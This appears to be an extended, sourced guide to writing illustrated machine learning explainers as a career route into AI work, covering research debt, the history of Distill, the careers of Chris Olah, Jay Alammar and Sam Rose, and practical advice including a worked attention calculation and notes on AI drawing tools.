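# Writing illustrated machine learning explainers as a route into AI and AI safety jobs

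## What illustrated explainers are and how research institutions treat them

An illustrated explainer is a web article that teaches an existing technical idea mainly through still or interactive figures. In machine learning, where programs learn from examples, the idea is usually a method or model design that researchers have already published. Chris Olah and Jay Alammar both became known through such articles and went on to jobs at AI companies, so newcomers often see explainers as a way into the field. Some hope explainers will lead them to work in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. They want to build career capital, meaning the skills, reputation, contacts and evidence of ability that make later jobs easier to get.

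Most explainers in the field concern neural networks, which are programs with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers set up the program, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors, so nobody writes the network's behaviour line by line. Today's language models use a neural network design called the transformer. Training doesn't reveal how the resulting network works, so interpretability researchers try to explain it by studying what happens inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, try to identify the network's internal computations.

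An explainer rewrites other people's research so that it is easier to understand, which is called distillation. (The same word is used for an unrelated training technique in which one model imitates another.) Research papers report new results, as do write-ups, which are public accounts of one's own experiments. Textbooks also distil research, but they have to cover a whole field, and in *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) doubted that one person could polish every idea in a field from scratch. Unlike popular science, which is written for outsiders, an explainer is for people who intend to use the idea. Olah insisted on this in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, and described the early illustrations as a contribution to machine learning itself.

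Explaining and discovering overlap more than these definitions suggest. Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* uses diagrams that readers can manipulate to explain a standard trick for speeding up training, in which each adjustment continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. According to an editorial by the journal that published the article (Distill, 2018), turning a mental picture into a working interface showed Goh where the picture was incomplete. Olah and Carter claimed more generally that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as finding it. They had an interest in saying so, but Goh's case is consistent with their claim.

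### Research debt

Olah and Carter, who both worked at Google Brain, Google's neural network research group, wrote their essay to name a problem they called research debt. Research debt is the effort that later researchers must spend because earlier ones explained their results poorly or left them in rough form. It is the scientific counterpart of technical debt, which programmers create when they ship messy code quickly and leave others to struggle with it. Bad notation, needlessly awkward definitions, and important ideas whose finished version exists only in a few people's heads all add to research debt. Olah and Carter compared reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller, and argued that researchers take pride in a climb that good tutorials could have made much easier.

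The case for reducing the debt rests on the hours researchers spend explaining and understanding work. Suppose that *N* researchers all want to understand one another's work. If each spends *a* hours explaining their own work, the field spends *N* × *a* hours on explaining, which grows linearly with its size. If each also spends *b* hours understanding the work of each of their *N* − 1 colleagues, the field spends *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* hours on understanding, which grows quadratically. Ten times as many researchers would spend roughly a hundred times as many hours understanding one another's work.

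Some made-up numbers show the effect. Let 100 researchers each spend 10 hours explaining their own work and 1 hour understanding each colleague. Explaining takes 1,000 hours and understanding takes 9,900, or 10,900 in all. Now let everyone spend twice as long on explaining, and suppose that this halves the time each reader needs. Explaining rises to 2,000 hours, understanding falls to 4,950, and the total drops to 6,950. In a small group the same bargain loses time:

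| Researchers | Total hours at 10 h explaining, 1 h per colleague | Total hours at 20 h explaining, ½ h per colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 245 |
| 21 | 630 | 630 |
| 100 | 10,900 | 6,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,009,000 | 519,500 |

The time spent explaining and understanding work also limits how large a field can grow before it splits. Each member of the group of 100 spends 109 hours on this. With the better explanations, the same 109 hours would be enough to keep up with 178 colleagues instead of 99. When a field grows too large for people to follow in the time they have, they specialise and stop following the rest of it, which is how Olah and Carter explained the fragmentation of fields.

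Their essay contains no measurement of how many reading hours an extra hour of explaining saves, and in practice researchers read only a fraction of what their colleagues produce. The multiplier doesn't depend on those details, though, because one author's hour can save time for every reader. The problem is that the saving goes to the readers. If only one member of the group of 100 puts in the extra 10 hours, colleagues save 49.5 hours between them and the author saves none.

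Readers are also spread unevenly across the available explanations. Olah's most-read article, a tutorial on LSTMs (a network design for sequences that predates the transformer), drew several million reads. At that scale tiny improvements add up, since saving a million readers one second each saves about 280 hours in total. Olah told 80,000 Hours that an explanation about as good as the existing ones might find 100 or 1,000 readers. One that is better than all of them becomes the one everybody reads, which makes it much more valuable. The last stretch of polishing, which brings diminishing returns in most kinds of work, may therefore add most of an explainer's value. This is awkward for beginners, because a decent article on a topic that already has an excellent one will save readers very little time, even if its author learns a lot from writing it.

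Eight years after the essay, Oderinwale (2025) judged in *Distilling Research at Scale* that research debt was still growing because people were producing knowledge faster than they were explaining it.

### Distill and the theory of academic credit

Olah and Carter gave two main reasons why so few researchers do this work. For most good researchers, it wasn't worth taking time away from new results, and those who did want to distil had no career path because colleagues did not regard the work as a real research contribution. They didn't think it mattered much that some people may want their results to look difficult or may dislike explaining. Olah admitted on the blog colah (2017) that the articles there had often felt "illegitimate" next to research. Olah added that excellent distillers could get "awesome jobs", but through unofficial channels that were hard to see from outside, which made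 the path a big gamble.

Their remedy was Distill, an online journal for clear and interactive machine learning articles, which they launched on 20 March 2017 after some months of informal operation. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, backed it. Carter and Olah's launch announcement, *Distill* (2017), argued that without a venue such work doesn't count academically and the people who produce it can't draw on academic support. The idea was that a journal would turn an unconventional web page into a publication that a hiring or promotion committee could recognise. Nielsen's launch post, also titled *Distill* (2017), stressed that Distill had a serial number like any other journal and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, where academics count citations. The journal would also have a yearly prize of $10,000, paid from Distill's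 $125,000 endowment.

By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers, which had drawn more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations each. These figures are strong for a new journal but are limited evidence about explainers, because Distill also published original research and the average includes both. The editors pointed out that publishing mostly influential papers is easier for a journal that publishes few. The prize had attracted 59 submissions, but the editors had not yet awarded it, which they blamed partly on their own perfectionism.

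On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite, and Distill takes no new submissions. In their closing statement, Distill (2021), they wrote that they "no longer believe" the theory behind the journal. Publication in a journal like theirs did little to change how seriously institutions took unconventional work. The more liberal institutions already took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and the conservative ones did not change their view. Olah told 80,000 Hours that only a small group of institutions were near enough to the middle for publication in the journal to make a difference.

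The editors also concluded that the main obstacles for authors were the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that the articles demand, rather than the lack of a venue. Olah gave a rough figure in the interview. If a tutorial takes five times the effort of a paper, an academic who is counting publications will still write papers, even at a university that treats the two exactly alike. On this view, people make explainers because they badly want to, and no credit that a journal can realistically offer will attract many more authors.

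These conclusions are the impressions of a few insiders, who surveyed no hiring committees and had no comparison group. They still deserve some weight because the editors were giving up their own founding idea, which people rarely do on a whim. The claim about effort is hard to separate from Distill's own choices. Its submission rules warned authors to expect 100 hours or more per article, and the editors' spare time limited how many articles they could bring up to standard. A journal with a lower bar might have found more willing authors. The claim about institutions implies that someone who wants a job at a flexible institution can put an explainer on a personal site with little disadvantage, and that Distill, even when it was open, would have done little for someone seeking a traditional academic post.

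Running Distill wore out its volunteer editors. Most researchers lacked the design skills to produce a Distill article, so the editors taught them, which took 20 to 80 hours per article by the journal's 2018 estimate. The editors dropped the mentoring policy that year, but each article still needed significant work. They also had to accept or reject articles by authors they had coached, which both sides found hard.

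Complaints about favouritism made things worse. Few people were willing to build interactive articles, and many of them edited Distill or knew someone who did. Some outsiders called it corrupt for editors to publish in their own journal. Distill's rules barred editors from handling their own papers and required an independent "acting editor" instead. But the suspicion persisted, and the editors turned away several articles by their own members that they believed readers would have valued. In their closing statement, the editors defended such articles as a public good and argued that most authors would do better to self-publish on stand-alone websites.

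### Where explainers can appear in 2026

No journal has replaced Distill, but a few venues accept some of the same work. The closest match is VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualisation at IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on data visualisation. Distill's editors suggested it as an alternative venue in 2021. IEEE VIS scheduled the ninth edition for the afternoon of 9 November 2026 in Boston, with organisers from Google DeepMind, Apple, IBM and several universities. The workshop invites "explainables", interactive pieces that teach machine learning concepts, so people can submit an illustrated explainer as it is. However, a committee that gave little weight to publication in Distill is unlikely to give more to a half-day workshop.

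The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, has published a set of blog posts every year since 2022. According to ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026, a post may review past work or develop new intuitions about it, and its authors may present a poster at the main conference. Peer reviewers in the 2025 round did not know the authors' names and, by ICLR's account, looked at "clarity and pedagogy of the exposition" as well as new insights. The organisers designed the track to differ from Distill. They cite Distill's 100-hour standard as something to avoid, and ask for ideas and clear writing "rather than dynamic visualizations". In effect, they are trying a lower bar, which Distill never did. An author with a strong text and a few good still figures has a chance there without spending a month on animations that the organisers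 didn't ask for.

The organisers' reasons for running the track are similar to Distill's in 2017. ICLR notes that blog posts still earn less recognition than papers, so the incentives to write them are "largely personal". Those who keep up an active blog tend to be established researchers or companies with their own design teams.

In November 2025, the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced Beyond PDF, a web format for papers with interactive figures and videos. The journal still requires original contributions, which under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* include surveys that "draw new connections". A plain tutorial on a known method doesn't qualify, however good its figures are.

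That leaves self-publication, as Distill's editors expected, and the tools for it have improved. Distill's template is still free to use, and *Bringing paper to life*, a newer template in the same tradition, lets authors write in Markdown, a simple text format, without knowing web programming. This saves some of the work of building the page, but authors still have to work out which figure would make the idea clear.

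## What explainers did for the careers of Chris Olah and Jay Alammar

Explainers played different parts in the two careers. Alammar's articles led to paid work explaining machine learning. Google took Olah on to do research at least ten months before his LSTM tutorial came out.

### Olah's route to Google Brain

Olah dropped out of the University of Toronto to attend the trial of a fellow member of a technology club, whom police had wrongly accused of making bombs. Between hearings, Olah worked on 3D printers. In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 $100,000 to pursue their own projects. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the fellowship's approval mattered more than the money, because adults who had opposed the plan changed their minds once a third party backed it.

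About a year later, Olah switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen was writing a textbook on neural networks and trying out the material in a seminar series in Toronto. For six months to a year, Nielsen treated Olah much like a graduate student. Olah then began writing to research groups to ask for a visit. Olah spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher who was looking for PhD students. It led to a place that Olah didn't take up. Olah also gave talks at several groups on research with, in Olah's words, "very modestly interesting results". After a talk at Google, the senior engineer Jeff Dean offered Olah an internship, which lasted two years.

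This account doesn't include the blog, though Olah had posts to show by then. In the post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (April 2014), Olah showed that a common type of neural network layer can stretch and bend data but usually can't tear it. If one group of points forms a disc and another forms a ring around it, a network with only two neurons per layer can't separate them, however many layers it has. With three neurons in a layer, the network can lift the disc out of the ring.

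The post has animations and reads like a tutorial, but it is closer to a research write-up than an explainer. It contains proofs and a small experiment, and Olah called it a "developing research project". Olah thanked Bengio, Nielsen and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with Olah, for comments on it, so people well placed to judge the work had seen it. Much later, Olah commented under the username colah that a decade of trying had produced little from the topological approach. If the post helped Olah's career in 2014, it was probably as evidence of ability.

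Olah wrote *Visualizing MNIST*, a guide to drawing complicated data on a flat page, as an intern in Dean's group at Google and posted it in October 2014, though some biographies date Olah's start at Google to 2015. Olah also did most of the work for *Visualizing Representations* (2015) during the internship. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM Networks* followed on 27 August 2015. A few weeks later, in a Reddit question-and-answer session, Corrado and Olah introduced Olah as a "wandering machine learning researcher" whom Google was hosting, and Olah mentioned having done three internships there.

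| Date | Article | Olah's position | Type of article |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* | No sign of a Google post yet | Research in progress |
| October 2014 | *Visualizing MNIST* | Google intern | Mainly explanation |
| January 2015 | *Visualizing Representations* | Google intern | Research and explanation |
| August 2015 | *Understanding LSTM Networks* | At Google Brain | Explanation |

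The LSTM tutorial therefore can't have won Olah the internship. It may have helped Olah's later career, since it made Olah widely known, and by September 2015 some graduate courses were using the blog as supplementary reading. But Olah has described spending much of the internship writing blog posts and trying to visualise neural networks, so to a large extent the job gave Olah the time to write the explainers.

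### From Google Brain to Anthropic

At Google, Olah used drawing to find things out as well as to explain them. In one example from *Visualizing Representations*, his colleagues had built a network that turned an English sentence into a list of numbers and then turned the numbers into a French sentence. Olah plotted many of these lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The sentences were grouped mostly by their first word, which surprised the team. Olah suspected that researchers were missing similar surprises in many models because such pictures were inconvenient to make.

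DeepDream, the 2015 project that made Google's networks famous for hallucinatory images, also combined pictures with research. Olah's colleague Alex Mordvintsev discovered the effect by altering an image until it strongly activated part of a network. Olah dropped everything else to join him, and used the method to draw what a network associated with particular objects. When the network drew barbells, it included muscular arms, presumably because photographs of barbells usually show people lifting them. The images brought a month or two of excitement and many emails from psychologists. Olah didn't think the attention helped the research much, because the team didn't yet understand what it had found.

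After a few years, Olah wanted to build a group around one approach to interpretability and share its work publicly as it went. Olah, Dean and Olah's manager agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for this, so in 2018 Olah moved to OpenAI and founded an interpretability team called Clarity.

Some accounts say a paper in Distill got Olah the OpenAI job. Olah's account to 80,000 Hours mentions only the wish to build a team, not a paper. Both could be true. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) presented new interpretability research in Distill in March 2018, while Olah was still a research scientist at Google. A paper like that would have shown OpenAI what such a team could do. But it reported original research, so even if it led to the job, it doesn't show that explaining other people's work would have done the same.

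Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic. Explainers did little to connect Olah with Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, because the two were already friends when Olah was still working on 3D printers. In an essay that covers the history of interpretability, Amodei praised Olah's research, describing Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the inside of neural networks. By June 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) profiled Olah for *Fortune*, the Anthropic stake had made Olah a billionaire, so this is an unusual career to base plans on.

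### The value of combining two skills

Olah attributes the early success to a combination of skills. Olah was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but "very plausibly, for a while" was the best in the world at the two together. Schools and universities train many people to excel at standard skills, but far fewer people compete at any particular combination, so it is easier to be the best at one.

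Olah calls this working on the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. For machine learning and drawing, a person is on the frontier if nobody else is at least as good at both skills and better at one. The best researcher and the best artist are usually on it, but so are some people who are second-rate at each skill alone.

Being on the frontier isn't worth much by itself, because most combinations of skills are useless. Fifty skills make 1,225 possible pairs, and few employers need a pair like statistics and juggling. Olah accepted this and said that choosing a useful pair takes taste. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that people who combine disciplines can find that neither one wants to hire them, as can happen to a philosopher of economics. Olah replied that the illustrations didn't have this problem, because machine learning researchers wanted them. On this view, the skills can come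 from anywhere as long as an established group values the result.

The size of the field matters too. To use invented numbers, if one machine learning researcher in a thousand can both explain new methods and draw them clearly, a field of 1,000 researchers contains one such person and a field of 100,000 contains a hundred. Olah arrived when the field was small. Google Brain had about 30 people, and he told 80,000 Hours that its small size and rapid growth made it easier to get in.

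Many more people now combine machine learning with drawing. Alammar started a blog partly out of gratitude to earlier explainers, including Olah. By 2023 Alammar was recommending an article by a colleague, Luis Serrano, to beginners instead of *The Illustrated Transformer*, Alammar's most famous article. *The Illustrated Transformer* assumed that readers already knew about earlier network designs, which newcomers could by then skip. If even the best-known explainer of the transformer can be replaced by a newer one, a beginner who covers the same topic can't expect the combination of machine learning and drawing to be rare.

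This suggests looking for a different pair of skills, though it doesn't refute the general argument. Olah thought that managing people was a very valuable addition to technical skill, and that web development was underrated in science. Researchers tend to reduce results to averages and line charts because these are easy to work with. Someone who can build an interactive tool can look through the individual cases and notice what the averages don't show. Using web skills this way is closer to interpretability research than writing another tutorial.

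### Olah's advice on university, visas and cold emails

Olah doesn't recommend the same path to most people. People who email Olah most often ask whether to go to university, and Olah thinks almost all of them should. Leaving university suits people who can work hard for long periods without anyone making them. Olah's test is whether someone has already completed a large project on their own initiative and can support themselves financially. Many of the Thiel Fellows who did well had completed such projects, and some had finished a degree before they turned 20.

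Visas are a more practical obstacle. Olah, a Canadian, said that almost all US work visas require an undergraduate degree, and entered the US on a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". During the fellowship, Olah had no visa and had to stay in Canada, away from the other fellows in California. Olah had also underestimated the social drawbacks of not being at university, which makes it much easier for young people to find friends and partners.

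Employers in machine learning are less strict about degrees. Olah said most institutions care mainly about impressive results, and that one university had even encouraged Olah to apply for a professorship. In the Reddit session, someone with a computer science degree but little experience and no academic contacts asked about their chances of getting a job in neural networks. Greg Corrado, who co-founded Google's deep learning group, suggested building "a demo, a tool, something cool". An interactive explainer with working code fits that advice better than an article with still pictures.

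Olah also believes in cold emails, although 99% of those he receives are terrible. Even a polite request for half an hour of general career advice is unlikely to get a reply. He recommends choosing someone whose work is exciting, preferably someone a little less famous, and reading their papers closely before writing. Many of the emails that mattered most to him were under a page long, but he had read about five of the recipient's papers first. Few people make that effort, so it isn't very hard to write the best email a researcher gets that week.

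### Jay Alammar

Alammar's blog had a more direct effect. Alammar was a software engineer with no research group nearby and no base in Silicon Valley. Google's free public release of TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, prompted Alammar to start learning in late 2015. In the 2023 What's AI podcast interview *Building LLM Apps and the Challenges that come with it*, Alammar said that months of study felt unsatisfying without something to show for them. Launching a product would have taken skills a beginner didn't have yet, so articles were a good middle ground.

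Alammar shared the posts on Reddit. In a later interview, Data Science Dojo's *RAG, AI Education & Transformation Within Industry*, Alammar said the first few led to conversations with Udacity, an online education company, and then to work on its deep learning courses. Alammar said a lunchtime conversation with Serrano, a colleague there, was perhaps the biggest single boost to Alammar's way of explaining things, and that students' reviews of the lessons also helped. By 2023 the blog had drawn about 6 million page views, many of them for the transformer articles.

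Alammar joined Cohere around 2021. The company sells language models to businesses, and one of its founders co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Such a company would have good reason to want someone whose article had taught so many programmers how transformers work, although Alammar hasn't said exactly how the offer came about. Alammar recommends sending a finished draft to the researchers whose paper it explains, using the email addresses usually listed on the paper's first page. They can correct mistakes, and some become useful contacts. A draft like that also meets Olah's standard for a cold email, because writing a good explainer requires reading the paper closely.

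Alammar is Director and Engineering Fellow at Cohere, and the job is education and practical advice, which is applied work rather than safety research. Alammar gives talks, draws diagrams and helped create LLM University, the company's free course on language models. Alammar also advises businesses on what to build first, and often tells them to start by having a model reorder the results of their existing search system, because this is quick to set up and can't invent facts. Alammar was still at Cohere after January 2025, since a speaker biography on the website of PyData, a series of data analysis conferences, gives the same title and mentions Alammar's article on DeepSeek-R1, a model released that month.

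Alammar has also done some interpretability work. Around the end of 2020, Alammar released Ecco, a free software library for visualising what happens inside transformer language models, and published illustrated articles that used it. This is the closest Alammar's work has come to the research that safety teams do, but the job that followed was still in education and applied work.

### Sam Rose

More recently, the career of Sam Rose, a programmer who makes interactive articles about how software works, followed the same pattern. In *2025*, a review of that year published under the name samwho, Rose traced the change to *Load Balancing*, a 2023 article on how websites share traffic between servers. Rose had been blogging since 2011, but no earlier post had spread as widely as this one did after another well-known developer shared it. A second interactive article did nearly as well. Rose cut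 the day job to four days a week to see whether teaching could become a living, and found that the well-paid freelance work wasn't what Rose wanted to do.

In July 2025 ngrok, a company that makes networking tools for programmers, sent an email with the subject line "What if you worked at ngrok?" Rose started there in September as a Developer Educator and called it "my first job in marketing", having previously worked only in engineering departments. Rose worked full-time for five to six weeks on the first big article, which explained how AI companies avoid processing the same text twice.

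Companies that sell tools to programmers, such as Cohere and ngrok, have a commercial reason to hire good explainers, because people who can attract and teach programmers bring in customers. The work therefore tends to be close to marketing, even when the articles are as technical as Rose's.

### The writers nobody hears about

These three careers are well known because they went well. People who wrote good explainers but never got a job from them are rarely interviewed about it on podcasts. Alammar told What's AI that writing about what you learn will "help open doors", and it did for Alammar. But nobody has counted how many people have tried this route, and three successes among 30 people would mean much better odds than three among 30,000.

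Even a count of the failures wouldn't show how much the articles help, because people who can finish a good explainer tend to be capable and persistent, and employers might have hired many of them anyway. Olah guessed that self-motivation matters more than anything else for people who skip university, and it probably matters just as much for finishing a long article that nobody asked for. A fair comparison would need similar people who spent the same months on something else, such as experiments or software.

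Luck plays a part too. Rose wrote for twelve years before *Load Balancing* became popular, and many of Rose's posts since 2011 attracted few readers. Rose's first big article for ngrok got almost no attention until it reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers, three days after publication. Its readership before then was a poor measure of its quality.

Nobody has published a study of everyone who tried this route, which would be better evidence than anecdotes. Someone could, for example, trace what happened to the people who entered for Distill's prize.

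## How to make an illustrated explainer and what it costs

An author picks an idea, studies it until they understand it, decides what readers already know, and draws the figures. They then check the figures against the original paper and its code, send a draft to the paper's authors, publish, and correct the mistakes that readers find. In practice the order is looser, because the author tends to return to the paper while drawing.

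### Choosing an idea and understanding it

The idea should be important and badly explained, since the best explanation of a topic gets most of the readers. One sign that an idea is badly explained is that the author struggled to learn it. Alammar told What's AI that he would struggle hard with a concept, finally understand it, and then see an easier way he could have learned it. But a struggle can also come from gaps in the author's background, so it helps to read the best existing explanations. An author who can't find where those explanations confuse readers should probably choose another topic.

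Neglected results are also worth considering as topics. Olah told 80,000 Hours about an essay by the mathematician William Thurston. As Olah understood it, the essay describes how someone can kill a field by getting all the easy results and explaining them badly. Nobody gets credit for redoing the work, and few people understand it well enough to build on it. An explainer can help more people understand the work without needing a new result.

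Olah also suggests practicing how to choose research problems by listing some candidates and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten. This should work for explainer topics too, and it takes about an hour, while writing the article to find out whether a topic is good can take months.

Olah had less advice about reaching a clear understanding. His method is to get "really annoyed" with how he understands something until it "feels nice". A more definite test is to work through a small example by hand with numbers, because getting stuck shows which part you don't understand.

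### Deciding what readers already know

Experts often write explanations that hardly anyone else can follow. Olah found it mysterious that when readers complain, these experts put a lot of work into a new version that is even harder to read, though it still looks easy to them.

Olah guesses that the expert has free working memory and motivation that readers lack. The expert memorised the terms long ago, while readers have to hold each new one in mind as they go. The expert also knows why the idea matters and has already got through the hard parts. When readers complain, the expert adds definitions and qualifications, which give them even more to remember.

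Olah said working memory holds about seven items, though he added that he was no psychologist. An author who introduces queries, keys, values, dot products, scaling, softmax and heads in one paragraph about transformers has filled the reader's working memory before explaining anything.

Olah's remedies reduce how much readers must remember:

- Put related things next to each other in a diagram, so that readers can look instead of remembering.
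- Label the parts of an equation on the equation itself.
- Leave out any term that readers can do without.
- Arrange the article so that few passages depend on something far away, and put a reminder in the margin where one does.

None of this means leaving out the hard part. Olah warned against dumbing an idea down until the important thing is missing.

Readers also need a reason to keep going. Alammar (2018) gave them one in *The Illustrated Transformer* before introducing queries or keys. People easily understand the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", but a program needs some way to connect "it" with the animal and not the street. Readers who wonder how a program could do that will put up with some technical detail.

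Olah's theory is based on experience rather than experiments, but writers can easily test their own drafts by asking someone from the intended audience to read a page and then explain what a term at the top of it meant.

### Drawing the figures

Alammar estimated that *The Illustrated Transformer* has about 20 figures, and that each was in its sixth or seventh version by the time he published it. That makes about 120 to 140 drawings for one article.

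Many of the early versions were wrong. Alammar would read part of the paper, draw what he thought it meant, then read another paragraph and find that it contradicted the drawing. It's much harder to be vague in a picture than in prose. For example, the original transformer was a translation program with an encoder that reads the sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. An author can write that the encoder passes its results to the decoder without knowing which layers are involved. An author who tries to draw this will notice the gap, because the arrow has to start and end somewhere. It starts at the top layer of the encoder and goes to every layer of the decoder.

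Alammar told Data Science Dojo that he could see flaws in a figure as soon as it was on the screen, and that he couldn't have skipped straight to version seven. Because a figure can take so many versions, the speed of the drawing tool matters a lot. Alammar's early tools were slow. While working with Serrano, he switched to Keynote, Apple's presentation program, and redrew and animated figures much faster.

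Over time he also settled on standard shapes for things like vectors (lists of numbers), so that readers don't have to learn a new picture each time. He borrowed some of these shapes from published papers. The shapes don't have to be literal. In *The Illustrated Transformer*, four boxes stand for a list of 512 numbers and three boxes for a list of 64, since readers at that stage only need to see which list is shorter.

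### A worked example: one attention step

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets the network use other words in the text when it processes a given word. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with every word's key, and the comparison determines how much of each value goes into the result. For one word, the formula is:

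output = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The query is *q*, the rows of *K* are the keys, the rows of *V* are the values, and *d* is how many numbers the query contains. The formula is complete, but it won't help most newcomers much.

Now take a text of two words. The query is (2, 0, 0, 0), the keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), and the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A figure could reveal the calculation one row at a time:

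| What the figure adds | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| The key, drawn beside the query | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| The dot product: multiply matching numbers and add them up | 4 | 0 |
| The score after division by √4, which is 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The weight, from the softmax | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The value multiplied by its weight | (0.88, 0) | (0, 0.12) |

Adding up the last row gives the output, (0.88, 0.12). The softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the first weight is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88.

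Alammar used the same order and left the formula until the end, when readers could match each symbol to something they had already seen. He told What's AI that a "wall of formulas" intimidated him when he was learning.

The division is the hardest step to justify. Alammar's article gives the usual reason, that it makes training more stable. A figure can show more concretely that, without the division, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02, so the second word would contribute almost nothing.

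The example also has the kind of flaw that makes an author write another version. The output is the same as the weights, but only because the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing the values to (3, 1) and (0, 2) gives an output of about (2.64, 1.12), which no longer looks like a pair of weights.

A more serious misreading comes from the usual diagram of attention, in which lines between words get thicker or darker as the weight increases. Readers can easily take a thick line from "it" to "animal" as proof that the network has worked out what "it" refers to. The weight only shows how much of one value goes into one calculation. The original transformer does eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. In Alammar's example, one head focuses mostly on "the animal" and another on "tired". When he put all the heads in one picture, he admitted that it was "harder to interpret".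 The one-head picture is clearer partly because it leaves out the other seven heads, and the caption should mention this.

### Checking, publishing and correcting

Alammar said that knowing he would have readers made him check the code as well as the paper, which he wouldn't have done if he had only been studying. The two can differ, so an author needs both. In July 2020 he corrected his figure of positional encoding, the numbers that give the network information about word order. He had based it on Google's code, which puts sine values in one half of the list of numbers and cosine values in the other, whereas the paper alternates them.

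The next step is to send the draft to the people who wrote the paper, as Alammar advises. They have a reason to reply because the explainer spreads their ideas. In his article, Alammar thanks six of the transformer paper's eight authors for feedback on earlier versions, an unusual set of contacts for an outsider. Aidan Gomez, the co-author who later co-founded Cohere, isn't among the six, so the acknowledgment isn't evidence that the feedback led to Alammar's job there.

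Even readers like these miss some errors. Alammar also wrote that a word's own position will "clearly" get the highest weight. The calculation doesn't guarantee this, and in his own example, a head processing "it" focuses mostly on "the animal".

It makes sense to show a plan and a rough figure to a friend or colleague early on, and to wait until the draft is in good shape before approaching experts such as the paper's authors. Distill's editors wrote in their closing statement that their advice often came too late because an article's foundation was already set.

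Beginners often hesitate to publish because they aren't experts. Alammar dealt with this by telling readers that he was still learning and was sharing his notes. When people pointed out mistakes, he added an update or changed the figure. Distill let readers raise problems publicly after publication, and could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author didn't address it. Self-publishers can do much the same by adding dated corrections to the text and setting up a public page where readers can report errors.

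### How many hours it takes

Distill told authors to expect to spend 100 hours or more on an article, and its editors spent another 50 hours or more on some early ones. Together that is at least 150 hours, or at least 15 weeks for someone with ten free hours a week. Authors without such editors have to do some of that extra work themselves or accept a less polished result.

Other cases suggest the estimate is reasonable. Rose worked full-time for five to six weeks on one interactive article, which comes to 200 hours or more. Alammar hasn't given a total, but if each drawing took half an hour, the drawings alone would have taken him 60 to 70 hours.

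Interactive figures add a lot of time to making an explainer. Some of Alammar's early introductions to machine learning were detailed interactive web applications. He cut back on these for that reason, and found that conceptual drawings worked best anyway.

Research on whether interaction helps readers is mixed. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper about teaching interpretability to non-experts, describes an interactive tool whose users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used static blog posts or videos. It also describes a comparison of four interactive tutorials with PDF versions of the same material. The interactive versions improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group, including people who got no tutorial. Something else about the test probably caused that drop, so the result is weak evidence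 about interactive explainers of language models.

According to *PatchLens*, no existing tool runs a research-scale model live on text the reader chooses, because a web browser can't handle all of this at once. One well-known 3D tour shows every matrix multiplication in a small language model, but readers can't change the input.

A few still panels can often replace an interactive control. In the attention example, a slider could change the first number in the first key. As that number goes from 0 to 2 to 4, the first word's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98. Three small pictures can show this pattern, and the author can make them in an afternoon.

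### What AI tools speed up

Distill's estimate dates from before AI models could draw usable figures. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, the software developer Willison (2026) reported that models released in the second half of 2026 are much better at visual design than earlier ones. These models write code that produces the picture, so an author can move an arrow or fix a label without changing anything else. Willison prefers this method for explanatory diagrams, though it still needs supervision. When Google's Gemini 4 Neon made a poster about a rare parrot, all the numbers were correct, but Willison had to point out several places where the text didn't fit its box.

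Interactive figures also take much less work to make than they used to. In *Anatomy*, the developer wheresryan22 described giving Anthropic's Claude a one-line prompt and getting a working picture of a mechanical watch that readers can wind, slow down and take apart. Claude worked on it alone for just under two hours. However, the same agent that built the figure also checked it.

Short prompts leave many decisions to the model, which is one reason the result can differ from what the author wanted, according to *ViviDoc* (2026). The paper presents a system for making interactive documents, in which users can edit a written specification and then refine the page by chatting with the model. In a study with 12 people, users rated the system 5 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.58 for satisfaction with the documents. These ratings don't measure whether people would learn from the documents, and *Evaluating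 Interactivity* (2026) calls judging the quality of AI-made interactive explanations an open challenge. Another system, *PaperVoyager* (2026), turns a whole research paper into an interactive web page. Its developers compared the results with expert-made pages for 19 papers.

The main danger is a figure that looks professional but is wrong. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, lists incorrect labels, misleading layouts, impossible numbers and bad notation among the common faults. In *SciDiagBench* (2026), every AI diagram tool tested scored lower on content than on structure, and three scored highest on looks.

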